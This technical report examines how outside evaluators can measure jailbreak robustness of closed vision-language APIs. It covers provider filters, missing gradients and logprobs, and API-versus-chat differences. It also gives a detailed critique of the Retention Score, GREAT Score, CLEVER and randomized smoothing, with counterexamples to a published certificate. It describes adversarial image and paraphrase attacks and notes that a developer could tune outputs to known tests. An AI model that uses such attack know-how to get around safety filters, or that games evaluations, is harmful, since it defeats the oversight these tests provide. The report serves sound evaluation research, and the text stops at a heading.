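# Measuring the robustness of closed vision-language services through their APIs

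## What an outside evaluator can see and test

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can photograph a circuit board and ask which part has burnt out, or upload a chart and ask for the trend. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell access to such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the company's servers and receive replies. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, stay on those servers.

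Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Robustness is how well this safe behaviour survives changes to the input, including changes that an adversary chooses. Images make robustness harder to achieve because an attacker of a vision-language model can alter the pixels as well as the words, as Li, Chen and Ho (2024) point out in *Retention Score*. They devised a robustness score that requires no attack and applied it to two closed services, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Newer models have since replaced both, but an outsider who tests their successors is in much the same position, able to send queries and read the responses.

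### The path of a call

In this report, "service" means the model together with the provider's filters, instructions and error messages, since a caller interacts with all of these through the API.

When an evaluator sends a photograph and a question, an input filter may examine them and block the request. Otherwise, the model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An output filter may then withhold the answer or cut it off. The evaluator receives text, an error or an empty reply.

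How much a caller learns about a block depends on the provider. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the Gemini API for cloud customers returns one set of codes for rejected prompts and another for answers blocked by a filter. It also leaves different fields of the reply empty in the two cases, so a program can tell them apart. The Gemini API for developers gives less detail. According to Google's *Safety settings* guide, blocking either a prompt or an answer makes the call fail with an HTTP 400 error, and one of the error codes, "safety", covers both.

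Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal in Claude's API. A classifier may stop an answer midway, in which case the call counts as successful and carries a "refusal" marker, sometimes after a few words of text. An input that fails a validation check produces a 400 error. When the model itself declines, it does so in ordinary prose. OpenAI's developer guide to safety checks describes another possibility, in which the service holds back an answer while it runs further checks and returns no text if they fail. Such a delay is weak evidence about the request, since OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules.

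The robustness of a service differs from the robustness of the model behind it. If a model writes something abusive in reply to one prompt in ten, and an output filter catches nine in ten of those replies, the model fails on 10% of prompts but the service fails on 1%. If the provider then loosens the filter, the service's failure rate rises even though the model's weights haven't changed. Google Cloud says its own filters form a barrier against harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior".

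A company that wants to offer the service to customers needs the service's failure rate. Someone who expects the same model to appear elsewhere, behind other filters or none, needs the failure rate of the model itself, which is hard to measure from outside. When a filter blocks an answer, the evaluator usually cannot see the text, and so cannot tell whether it was harmful or blocked by mistake. Customers can switch off some of Google's filters, but Google always keeps its built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. Even with every optional filter off, an evaluator is therefore still testing the model together with these protections.

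### What is missing without the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into grades. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs they have designed and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities used to choose each word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, activations (the internal signals an input produces) and gradients, and can train it further.

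Of the things an outside evaluator lacks, gradients matter most for testing robustness. A gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel would move the output towards a target. An attacker can use it to improve the whole image at each step instead of searching for useful changes through repeated queries. Casper and colleagues report that white-box attacks dominate research on vision systems for this reason. Gradients give less of an advantage with text, because they handle its discrete units badly, and because people and search programs do well against language models by writing prompts through trial and error. A black-box evaluator of a VLM is therefore probably at a greater disadvantage when testing images than when testing text.

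An evaluator with black-box access can still run fixed sets of test prompts, write attacks by hand, or search for them with repeated queries. An attack built on an open model may also work on a closed one, and Casper and colleagues count such transferred attacks among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2. The evaluator cannot run direct gradient attacks, attack the model's internal representations, or inspect its internal mechanisms. Further training to bring out dormant abilities is also impossible unless the provider sells that training as a feature.

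Some closed services have let evaluators see token probabilities as well as the text of a reply, but providers have been removing access to them. These probabilities are useful because they can change before the text does. For example, the chance that a reply opens with a refusal might fall from 99% to 70% while the visible answer stays the same, which shows a tester that the last change to the input had an effect. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned these values and was told that the 3.X models were working as intended. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call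 Claude, lists requests for token probabilities as ignored.

The same layer ignores the "seed", a number meant to make a random choice repeatable, and rejects any temperature below 1 for recent Claude models. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and testers have often lowered it to get steadier answers. When they can't, they have to send the same input several times and report how much the answers vary.

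*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, requires no knowledge of the internals and is easy to repeat. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they object that the results depend on which inputs the evaluator thought of, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Although a harmful answer proves that a failure exists, an evaluator cannot prove that there are none from any finite number of harmless answers without making assumptions about how the system behaves on untested inputs.

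### Terms for changes, attacks and outcomes

A perturbation is a change to an input, such as slightly brightening some pixels. A norm measures its size. If a perturbation changes three pixel values by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or 0.07. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.06.

A figure for the size of a perturbation means little unless the norm is known. Li and colleagues limited one of their image attacks to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no value could change by more than about 0.063. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if every one changes by that amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 24. Text has no natural scale for measuring changes, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues therefore use an encoder to convert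 prompts into lists of numbers and measure distances between those lists.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it should refuse. For example, a model declines to write a threatening letter, but writes it when the same request comes with a specially altered picture.

A judge, which can be a classifier, another model or a person, decides whether the letter is in fact threatening. For their image tests, Li and colleagues used the Perspective API, a text-rating service that gives each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and set the threshold for toxicity at 0.5.

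The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attacked prompts, that the judge counts as successes. The two rates can differ widely. If a tester attacks 20 prompts ten times each and gets 18 harmful responses, spread over 12 of the prompts, the ASR is 9% by attempt and 60% by prompt.

### Attacking the service or scoring ordinary responses

In one family of tests, the tester fixes a threat model (what the attacker may know and change) and a budget, attacks the service, and reports the attack success rate (ASR). Each success is hard to dispute because anyone can read the harmful response. A low ASR is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the service is robust or that the attack was poor. Li and colleagues stress that a stronger, undiscovered attack may always exist. Attacks that optimise an input step by step also take a lot of time and money, and the tester cannot run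 gradient-based ones directly on a closed service. Li and colleagues ran a gradient-based image attack on three open models, but reported only their own score for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision.

One family of methods sends inputs that nobody has optimised to cause harm, rates the responses, and infers from the ratings how hard it would be to make the system produce harmful output. The result is a proxy score, which takes less effort to obtain than a test with real attacks and is used in its place. The Retention Score, for instance, starts from the gap between the non-toxic and toxic ratings of each response. It suits a closed API because it needs only the responses and a judge to rate them, not gradients.

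A service might respond correctly to a thousand natural photographs and still fail on one that an attacker has tuned to cause an error, because tuning searches for the inputs that ordinary sampling misses. Anyone who relies on a proxy score therefore needs either a mathematical argument that connects typical responses to the worst case, or evidence that the score has matched the results of real attacks.

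### The API and the consumer product

Both families usually run through the API, but most people use these models in a chat application. The application may be a different system, with its own system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's words) and its own moderation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, but that can only be true of the system that received the queries.

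Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put the same 401 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT's chat interface and to OpenAI's API. Of these, 198 came from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. The researchers accessed the chat interface through automated browser sessions without logging in, where GPT-5.3 Instant was then the default model, and called the corresponding version through the API at its default settings. They asked each question through each channel three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses within one week.

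| Benchmark and channel | Correct, search off | Correct, search on | Questions with inconsistent answers over three runs, search off | The same, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, chat | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, chat | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

With search off, the chat interface did slightly worse than the API on both benchmarks, though the difference on BBQ fell just short of statistical significance. With search on, it was 3.8 points ahead on SafetyBench. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the gap once and subtract it from every later API result.

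Some of the difference between channels is chance, because the same channel can give different answers to the same question. To separate chance from the effect of the channel, Encarnación and colleagues compared pairs of responses. On SafetyBench with search off, two API responses to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two chat responses 8.2%, and an API response and a chat response 10.3%. Across both benchmarks and both search settings, responses from different channels disagreed 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as responses from the less consistent channel. The channel therefore has an effect, but it is modest compared with the randomness within channels. The researchers deliberately left system prompts and moderation unchanged, so they could not trace the effect to a particular layer.

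This is indirect evidence about the robustness of VLMs, because the questions contained no images or jailbreaks and went to only one company's model. A filter that hardly matters for multiple-choice questions could matter a great deal under attack in either channel, and these results don't show which channel would be more robust.

Only six of the study's 4,812 responses were refusals. They came from four BBQ questions, none of which drew a refusal on all three runs in either channel. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail which gives way when the user simply resubmits the question is "functionally useless as a safety mechanism". Six refusals are weak evidence for such a strong claim, particularly as these questions had acceptable answers among their options and refusing protected nobody. But inconsistent refusals are still a problem for testers, because a tester who runs each prompt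 once will record a refusal even if the next run would have answered.

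## How a score is computed from responses alone

The Retention Score builds on two earlier scores for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories. All three use the same reasoning. If a classifier rates the right category far above the others, and that gap can shrink only at a limited rate as the picture changes, then a small change cannot make the classifier choose the wrong category.

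### Estimating how fast the output can change

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". The margin, or gap between the top two categories, is 0.6. If the margin can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the image, measured in the ℓ2 norm (a maximum rate called the Lipschitz constant), then no change smaller than 0.6/2 = 0.3 can turn the answer into "dog".

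In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) based a score called CLEVER on this division. They wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular attack, because a successful attack shows only that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the classifier. A tester who wants assurance needs to know what size of change is too small to fool it.

The margin comes directly from the classifier's output, but the Lipschitz constant has to be estimated. It equals the largest gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood of the image, and checking every point in a space with 150,528 dimensions is impossible, so CLEVER samples points instead. For each image and each rival category, it draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points near the image, computes the gradient at every point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution,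 a curve from extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima and minima), to the 500 maxima. The curve has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by that estimate, up to a cap set by the size of the neighbourhood.

CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival category. This requires the model's weights, so anyone who has only an API cannot use CLEVER.

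CLEVER can also overestimate robustness for people who do have the weights. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample, in which a step added in front of a fragile classifier rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The classifier remains about as easy to fool, but CLEVER gives it a high robustness score because a rounded value stays constant between jumps, which makes the gradient zero at practically every sampled point. Weng and colleagues' own tests had already shown that the estimate could be too high. On one of their three large networks, for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target category, the score was larger than the ℓ2 size of a change that had already fooled the network.

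In a follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) handled steps like the rounding by replacing them with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This works if the tester knows the step is there, but an outsider usually doesn't.

### Replacing the gradients with a constant

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses no gradients. It averages the margin over many generated images and takes the maximum rate of change from a theorem instead of measuring it.

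The images come from a generator G, a model that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). Each number in z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The local score of one generated image is

g(G(z)) = √(π/2) · max{f_c(G(z)) − max_{k≠c} f_k(G(z)), 0}

Here f_k is the probability the classifier assigns to category k, and c is the correct category. The difference inside the braces is the margin. If the classifier mislabels the image, the margin is negative and the formula replaces it with zero, because no change to the image is needed to cause an error.

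The factor √(π/2) comes from a result about averages over normally distributed noise, which follows from Stein's lemma. Adding standard normal noise to the input of a function with values between 0 and 1, then averaging the results, gives a new function that cannot change faster than √(2/π), or about 0.798, per unit of ℓ2 distance, however jagged the original. Dividing the margin by 0.798 is the same as multiplying it by √(π/2), or about 1.253. CLEVER estimates a new divisor for each image, while GREAT Score uses the same one for every image and every classifier. The limit, and any guarantee built on it, applies to the noise-averaged function and not to the classifier's response to a single picture.

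To compute the score, the program picks a category at random, draws z, generates an image of that category, runs it once through the classifier and records g. It repeats this, typically for 500 images, and takes the mean.

Since the method needs only output probabilities, Li and colleagues were able to apply it to six online face-analysis services that return probabilities for "male" and "female". They generated 500 faces in each of four groups (old, young, with glasses and without), and the services' overall scores ranged from 0.580 to 1.048. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses. A generated face has no true gender, so the researchers used another classifier's predictions as the correct labels, and that classifier's mistakes could count against the services.

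A GREAT Score also depends on how a classifier's confidence values are scaled. Li and colleagues rescaled the outputs of 17 classifiers to bring their ranking closer to one based on attacks, and one classifier's score rose from 0.507 to 1.216. This kind of rescaling preserves the order of the categories, so fooling the classifier took just as large a change as before, even though its score had more than doubled.

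### Turning a VLM into a two-category classifier

A VLM returns text instead of category probabilities, so the Retention Score adds a judge to rate the text. The VLM, written V, takes an image I and a prompt T and returns a response V(I, T). The judge J gives the response a toxic rating M_t and a non-toxic rating M_nt, which add up to 1. M stands for the VLM and judge together, so M(I, T) = J(V(I, T)).

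Li and colleagues count an image and prompt as non-toxic if M_nt is at least 0.5. They would like to know the size of the smallest change to the image or prompt that brings M_nt down to 0.5. The score is meant as a lower bound on that size.

In GREAT Score, the probabilities come from the classifier under test, so an input it almost misclassifies has a small margin. In the Retention Score, they come from a judge that is given only the VLM's finished text. Suppose a model, given a certain picture and prompt, writes abuse on 40% of runs and declines on the rest. If the tester gets a refusal, the judge will rate its toxicity near 0 and the margin will be near 1. Averaging over many calls will catch some of the abusive responses, but the margin of any one response measures the judge's confidence about that text, not how close the model came to writing something else.

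### Retention-I: new images, fixed prompts

The image version of the score keeps the prompts as they are and varies the picture. Its local score for a generated image G_I(z|I) and a prompt T is

g_I(z, T) = √(π/2) · {M_nt − M_t}⁺

Both ratings are for the response to that image and that prompt, and the raised plus sign means that negative values become zero. The Retention-I score is the average of these local scores:

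R_I = (1/(m·n)) · Σ_j Σ_i g_I(z_i, T_j)

The sums run over all m prompts (j = 1 to m) and all n generated images (i = 1 to n).

| Symbol | Meaning | What Li and colleagues used |
|---|---|---|
| G_I(z\|I) | An image similar to I, generated from random numbers z | Stable Diffusion, an open image generator |
| X = {T_1, …, T_m} | The set of prompts | Sentence openings for the model to continue |
| M_t, M_nt | The judge's toxic and non-toxic ratings | Ratings from the Perspective API |
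| n | The number of generated images | 100 per group of faces for the closed services |
| R_I | The Retention-I score | One average per group, then an average of the four groups |

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw random numbers z and generate an image from them.
2. Send the image to the service once with each prompt.
3. Pass every response to the judge and note the two ratings.
4. Subtract the toxic rating from the non-toxic one, replace a negative result with zero, multiply by √(π/2) and add the result to a running total.
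5. After the last image, divide the total by the number of images times the number of prompts.

With 100 faces and 20 prompts, each group's score for a closed service is an average over 2,000 responses.

Although the formula defines G_I as producing variations on a particular image I, Li and colleagues generated their faces from written descriptions, such as "a natural and professional photograph of a man's detailed face". Their scores therefore describe how a service responds to faces of a certain kind, not to pictures close to one given photograph.

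### Retention-T: new wording, fixed image

The text version holds the image still and rewords the prompts. Its local score is

g_T = √(π/2) · {M_nt(I, ψ(s(G_T(z|T)))) − M_t(I, ψ(s(G_T(z|T))))}⁺

The innermost term, G_T(z|T), is a paraphrase of the prompt T, generated from random numbers z. The encoder s turns the paraphrase into a list of numbers, and the decoder ψ turns the numbers back into text. The VLM receives that text with the image I, and the judge rates its response. R_T is the mean of g_T over n paraphrases of each of m prompts.

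To paraphrase, Li and colleagues used DiffuSeq, which *SeqDiffuSeq* (2022) describes as a text diffusion model built on an encoder-only Transformer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a sentence remains, so different noise leads to different wording. For s and ψ they used the two halves of BART, which *BART* (2019) says learns by reconstructing documents from corrupted copies. Its encoder takes in the whole text at once, and its decoder rewrites it from left to right. A paraphrase should come out of the two halves largely unchanged. It passes through them only so that the theory can measure changes of wording as distances.

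For each prompt, the algorithm draws z, generates a paraphrase, encodes and decodes it, sends the result to the VLM with the fixed image, has the judge rate the response, and adds the local score to a total. It repeats this a set number of times per prompt. After the last prompt, it divides the total by the number of responses. Li and colleagues took 20 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and had each paraphrased 50 times, which gave 1,000 prompts.

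Some paraphrases of harmful requests were no longer harmful. One published example is "What are viruss that infect and destroys data?" A model can answer that helpfully and harmlessly, and a judge should rate the answer as safe. The response then gets a high local score, even though it doesn't show whether the model would write a virus on request.

Retention-T also uses a different judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model that rates from 1 to 5 how far a response complies with a forbidden request. The formula needs two ratings that add up to 1, and Li and colleagues give no rule for converting the grade into them, although the choice greatly affects the score. If the tester spreads the five grades evenly from 0 to 1, a grade of 2 becomes a toxicity of 0.25 and a local score of 0.627. Dividing the grade by five instead gives a toxicity of 0.4 and a local score of 0.251.

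The formula works with any judge that gives two opposed ratings, not just a toxicity judge. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) applies the method to eight text-only language models, using the margin in refusal scores. *N-GLARE* (2025), another recent proposal for an efficient score, uses a model's internal representations instead. It needs no generated text and takes less than 1% of the resources of large-scale testing with attacks, but like CLEVER, it requires access to the model's weights.

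### A calculation with two images and two prompts

If the judge gives a response a toxicity of p, its non-toxic rating is 1 − p and the margin is 1 − 2p. The local score is then 1.253 × (1 − 2p) when p is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. Suppose a tester has generated two faces, A and B, and sends each with two prompts:

| Image and prompt | Toxicity p | Margin 1 − 2p | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
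| A, prompt 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.003 |
| A, prompt 2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| B, prompt 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.501 |
| B, prompt 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.128 |

The local scores add up to 2.632, and dividing by four gives a Retention-I of 0.658. The arithmetic for Retention-T is the same, with two paraphrases of each prompt instead of the two faces.

The highest possible score is √(π/2), about 1.253, and a service gets it only if every response has a toxicity of 0. Since the score is supposed to be a distance, it can't guarantee robustness to any perturbation larger than this, however robust the service is. Li and colleagues count a call that Gemini's filter blocks as having zero toxicity, so it gets the full 1.253.

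If no response has a toxicity above 0.5, clipping at zero has no effect, and the score is 1.253 × (1 − 2 × the average toxicity). The score then contains no more information than the average toxicity.

### What the average leaves out

Clipping discards the severity of the worst responses. In the example, the response to face A and prompt 2 had a toxicity of 0.6. Had it been 0.99, the score would still be 0.658. Without clipping, averaging the four margins would give a score of 0.595 for a toxicity of 0.6 and 0.351 for 0.99. Clipping makes sense for a classifier, because a wrong answer is equally wrong at any confidence. But toxic responses vary in how much harm they do, and clipping can make a mildly rude sentence count as much as a page of threats.

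Averaging hides how failures are distributed. One service might give every response a toxicity of 0.1, while another gives a clean response four times out of five and a response with a toxicity of 1 the fifth time. Both score 1.003, although only the second crosses the threshold, producing extreme content in a fifth of its responses.

The published figures are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4V averaged 1.206 over 8,000 responses, about 96.2% of the ceiling. That average could result from every response having a toxicity of about 0.019, or from about 300 responses being toxic and the rest not toxic at all. The difference matters to anyone choosing a service, and a count of the responses with toxicity above 0.5 would reveal it.

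Expected maximum toxicity, a measure from older work on toxicity, separates such cases better. As *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes it, the tester generates 25 responses to each prompt and keeps the highest rating. The first imaginary service would get 0.1. If the second fails at random on a fifth of its responses to every prompt, it would get about 0.996, because at least one of the 25 responses would almost always fail. The drawback is that each prompt requires 25 calls.

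Even the worst of 25 ordinary responses is far from the worst an adversary could obtain, because an attacker can keep retrying. If each try has a one-in-five chance of working, at least one of ten independent tries will work 89% of the time. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) similarly reports that, for guardrails whose instructions came from a standard optimiser, at least one attack got through within 40 tries on 80% of the examples.

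An attacker also chooses the inputs, whereas the Retention Score draws them at random. The sentence openings in the image test come from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text fragments from the web. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) explains that prompts got this label because GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of a model called CTRL consistently continued them with toxic text. Nobody picked them for their effect on GPT-4V or Gemini, whose developers had years to train against this kind of failure. The faces are ordinary portraits, and the paraphraser rewords a request without checking whether the new wording works better.

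## What the mathematical guarantee does and does not cover

A tester could still use randomly drawn inputs to learn about inputs chosen by an attacker if a theorem connected the two. Li and colleagues offer such a theorem, so they call the Retention Score a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the outcome. According to the theorem, a service with a Retention-I of 0.9 stays non-toxic under every change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below 0.9. But the proof has gaps, and simple counterexamples show that the theorem is false as stated.

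### The theorem and its proof

The theorem takes an image I and a set of prompts. It requires each prompt T to be non-toxic to begin with, so that the judge's non-toxic rating M_nt(I, T) is at least as high as the toxic rating. Then, as the number of generated images grows without limit, it promises for each prompt that

M_nt(I + δ, T) ≥ 0.5 for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R_I

For text, the same guarantee applies to the list of numbers that the encoder produces from a prompt. It covers every text that the decoder produces from a list less than R_T away from the prompt's list.

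Like CLEVER, the proof starts by dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant. This gives a valid safe radius for any function whose Lipschitz constant is known.

For the constant, Li and colleagues take over the limit of √(2/π), or about 0.798, from GREAT Score. It applies to an average H(x) = E[h(x + ε)], where h has values between 0 and 1 and ε is standard normal noise. Stein's lemma gives the gradient of this average:

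∇H(x) = E[ε · h(x + ε)]

The component of ε along any one direction is a standard normal random variable, whose average absolute value is 0.798. Since h never exceeds 1, the slope of H cannot exceed 0.798 in any direction, so this step is also correct.

Li and colleagues then apply the limit of 0.798 to the margin averaged over generated images. They conclude that adding δ to every generated image can lower the average score by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a change smaller than the score cannot bring it to zero. Finally, they average over the prompts to get R_I.

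### Noise in the generator instead of on the image

In Stein's lemma, the noise is added to the image itself. Changing the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average cannot change much. In the Retention Score, the noise goes into the image generator instead, and the generated pictures need not overlap at all with slightly changed versions of themselves.

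Suppose a generator always makes the top-left pixel black, and a service answers harmlessly when that pixel is black but abusively when it is even slightly lighter. Every generated picture gets a harmless answer, so the score is 1.253, the maximum. Raising one colour value of that pixel by 1/255, an ℓ2 change of about 0.004, makes every answer abusive. According to the proof, the average score should fall by no more than 0.004, but it falls by 1.253. The proof also assumes that the ratings change smoothly with the image, but a steep, smooth ramp can replace the jump, so this assumption doesn't exclude the example.

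The lemma limits how fast the average changes when someone shifts the random numbers fed into the generator. But an attacker edits pixels, and the edited picture may be one the generator would never produce.

Li and colleagues published both papers that use this step at peer-reviewed conferences, GREAT Score at NeurIPS in 2024 and Retention Score at AAAI in 2025. The black-pixel example also works against GREAT Score if the pixel decides a classifier's category instead of a VLM's answer.

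### From an average to each response

Even if the noise were added to the image, the limit would apply only to the average. A customer sends one picture and gets one response, which can be toxic even when the average is high.

Clipping negative margins to zero makes the problem worse. In the proof, the attack counts as a failure as long as the average clipped margin stays above zero. Because clipped margins are never negative, the average is above zero even if 99 of 100 responses are abusive and one is non-toxic.

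The average over prompts causes a separate error. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that each prompt's local score really is a safe radius for that prompt:

| Prompt | Non-toxic rating | Margin | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.253 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.627 |

Both prompts meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem implies that each is safe up to a radius of 0.627. But prompt B is already at the threshold, and the slightest change in the wrong direction makes its response toxic. The radius is an average, so A's strong result raises it without making B any safer. With 19 prompts like A and one like B, the radius would be 1.191, and B would be just as exposed. A guarantee for every prompt would have to use the lowest radius instead of the average, and the lowest radius is zero in both cases.

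GREAT Score's theorem avoids this mistake because it compares two averages. The average score is no larger than the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Li and colleagues adapted this bound on an average into a guarantee about each prompt.

### A test on ordinary classifiers

Li and colleagues checked GREAT Score's guarantee against an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. On 20 generated images and one classifier, every local score was below the size of the change the attack found. The averages for 17 classifiers followed the same pattern, with scores from 0.112 to 0.583 and successful changes from 1.084 to 1.943. However, they chose only classifiers that had kept some accuracy under attack in a public benchmark. This left out fragile classifiers, where a score that overstates robustness is most likely to be caught.

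Weng and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a 121-layer image classifier with no defence. An average ℓ2 change of 0.206 was enough to switch its prediction to its second-ranked category. GREAT Score would be a valid lower bound here only if the classifier's average margin were at most 0.164.

Rescaling the confidence values can raise the margin without making the classifier harder to fool. If the rescaling pushes the top probability close to 1, every correctly classified image scores close to 1.253, even though a change of 0.206 is still enough, on average, to fool the classifier. Weng and colleagues used photographs rather than generated images, but the theorem is meant to hold for any generator, including one that reproduces those photographs.

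The Retention Score has the same weakness. If the judge gave only ratings of 0 or 1, every non-toxic response would receive the full 1.253. The supposed safe radius would then depend on how the judge reports its confidence, which doesn't affect what the attacker has to do.

### The radius is small compared with the attack

Even a valid radius of 1.253, the largest possible Retention-I, would cover only a small part of the changes that the image attack in the same study could make. That attack could alter each colour value by up to 16/255, which on a 224 by 224 image allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 24.3, more than 19 times that radius.

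A change of 1.253 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.8/255, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If each altered value instead moves by the full 16/255, only 399 of the 150,528 values can move. The outcome of an attack with a change of 24 therefore can't confirm or disprove a guarantee that covers only changes up to 1.253.

For text, the radius is hard to interpret. A Retention-T of 0.3 is a distance between two lists of numbers, so a user can't tell from it how many words an attacker may replace or add. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate based on the number of changes would be more useful against attacks on words.

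### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers argued about a similar problem in 2018, when Goodfellow objected to CLEVER. His objection applied beyond his example of rounded pixel values, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a gradient can round to zero even where a classifier is sensitive. A user with a high CLEVER score gets no warning when this happens, so they cannot tell a robust classifier from a failed measurement.

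Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for white-box use and works on the classifier's raw outputs, before the conversion to probabilities that can flatten the gradient. They also tested their remedy for rounding on the 121-layer classifier, once with each colour value cut from 8 bits to 3 and once with JPEG compression. The average CLEVER score for the second-favourite category fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with fewer bits and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the classifier look more robust.

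The Retention Score doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients cannot distort it. But it can fail undetected, because the responses don't show whether 0.798 is a valid limit for the service.

### A guarantee for a smoothed system

Randomized smoothing does provide a valid guarantee, but for a system built for the purpose. Its operator makes many copies of an image, adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common category. For two categories, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 norm below

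R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here p is the probability, above one half, that a noisy copy gets the majority category, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would give the observed p, one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change δ. After this change, the classifier still gives the original category to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the noisy copies, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. The theorem holds however the classifier works, even if its answers are random, so it can also apply to a VLM that words its reply differently each time.

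The guarantee covers the majority vote over the classifier's outputs, not the classifier itself, so someone who sends a single image straight to the API gets no protection from it.

Certification also takes many calls, because the operator can only estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and limited the chance of reporting a false radius to 0.1%. If all n copies get the same answer, the largest radius they can report is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). The table applies this formula with σ = 0.5. The last column shows the calls needed to certify all 8,000 image-prompt pairs that Li and colleagues tested on GPT-4V using one call per pair.

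| Noisy copies per pair | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Calls for 8,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 8 million |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 80 million |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 800 million |

These are best cases, since a single differing answer shrinks the radius. More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Certifying a change of 24.3 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of about 6.4, which is more than six times the whole range from dark to bright and would leave nothing useful of the image.

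### Smoothing applied to commercial services

Smoothing needs only queries, so outsiders can apply it to closed services. Salman, Sun and colleagues did this in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) with four commercial image classifiers, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They certified 100 ImageNet photographs on each, using only 100 noisy copies per photograph to stay within budget. With their σ of 0.25 and Cohen and colleagues' 0.1% error limit, 100 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.375.

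A classifier that has seen few noisy images in training often gets them wrong, which lowers p and so does the same to the radius. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier to remove the noise. In a test on an open ImageNet classifier, smoothing alone certified the correct answer on 4% of images at a radius of about 0.5. Adding a denoiser trained without access to the classifier raised this to 31%, and one trained with access raised it to 33%. The guarantee then covers the denoiser, classifier and majority vote together, so it can't be used to rate the API as sold.

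### Smoothing a VLM and its judge

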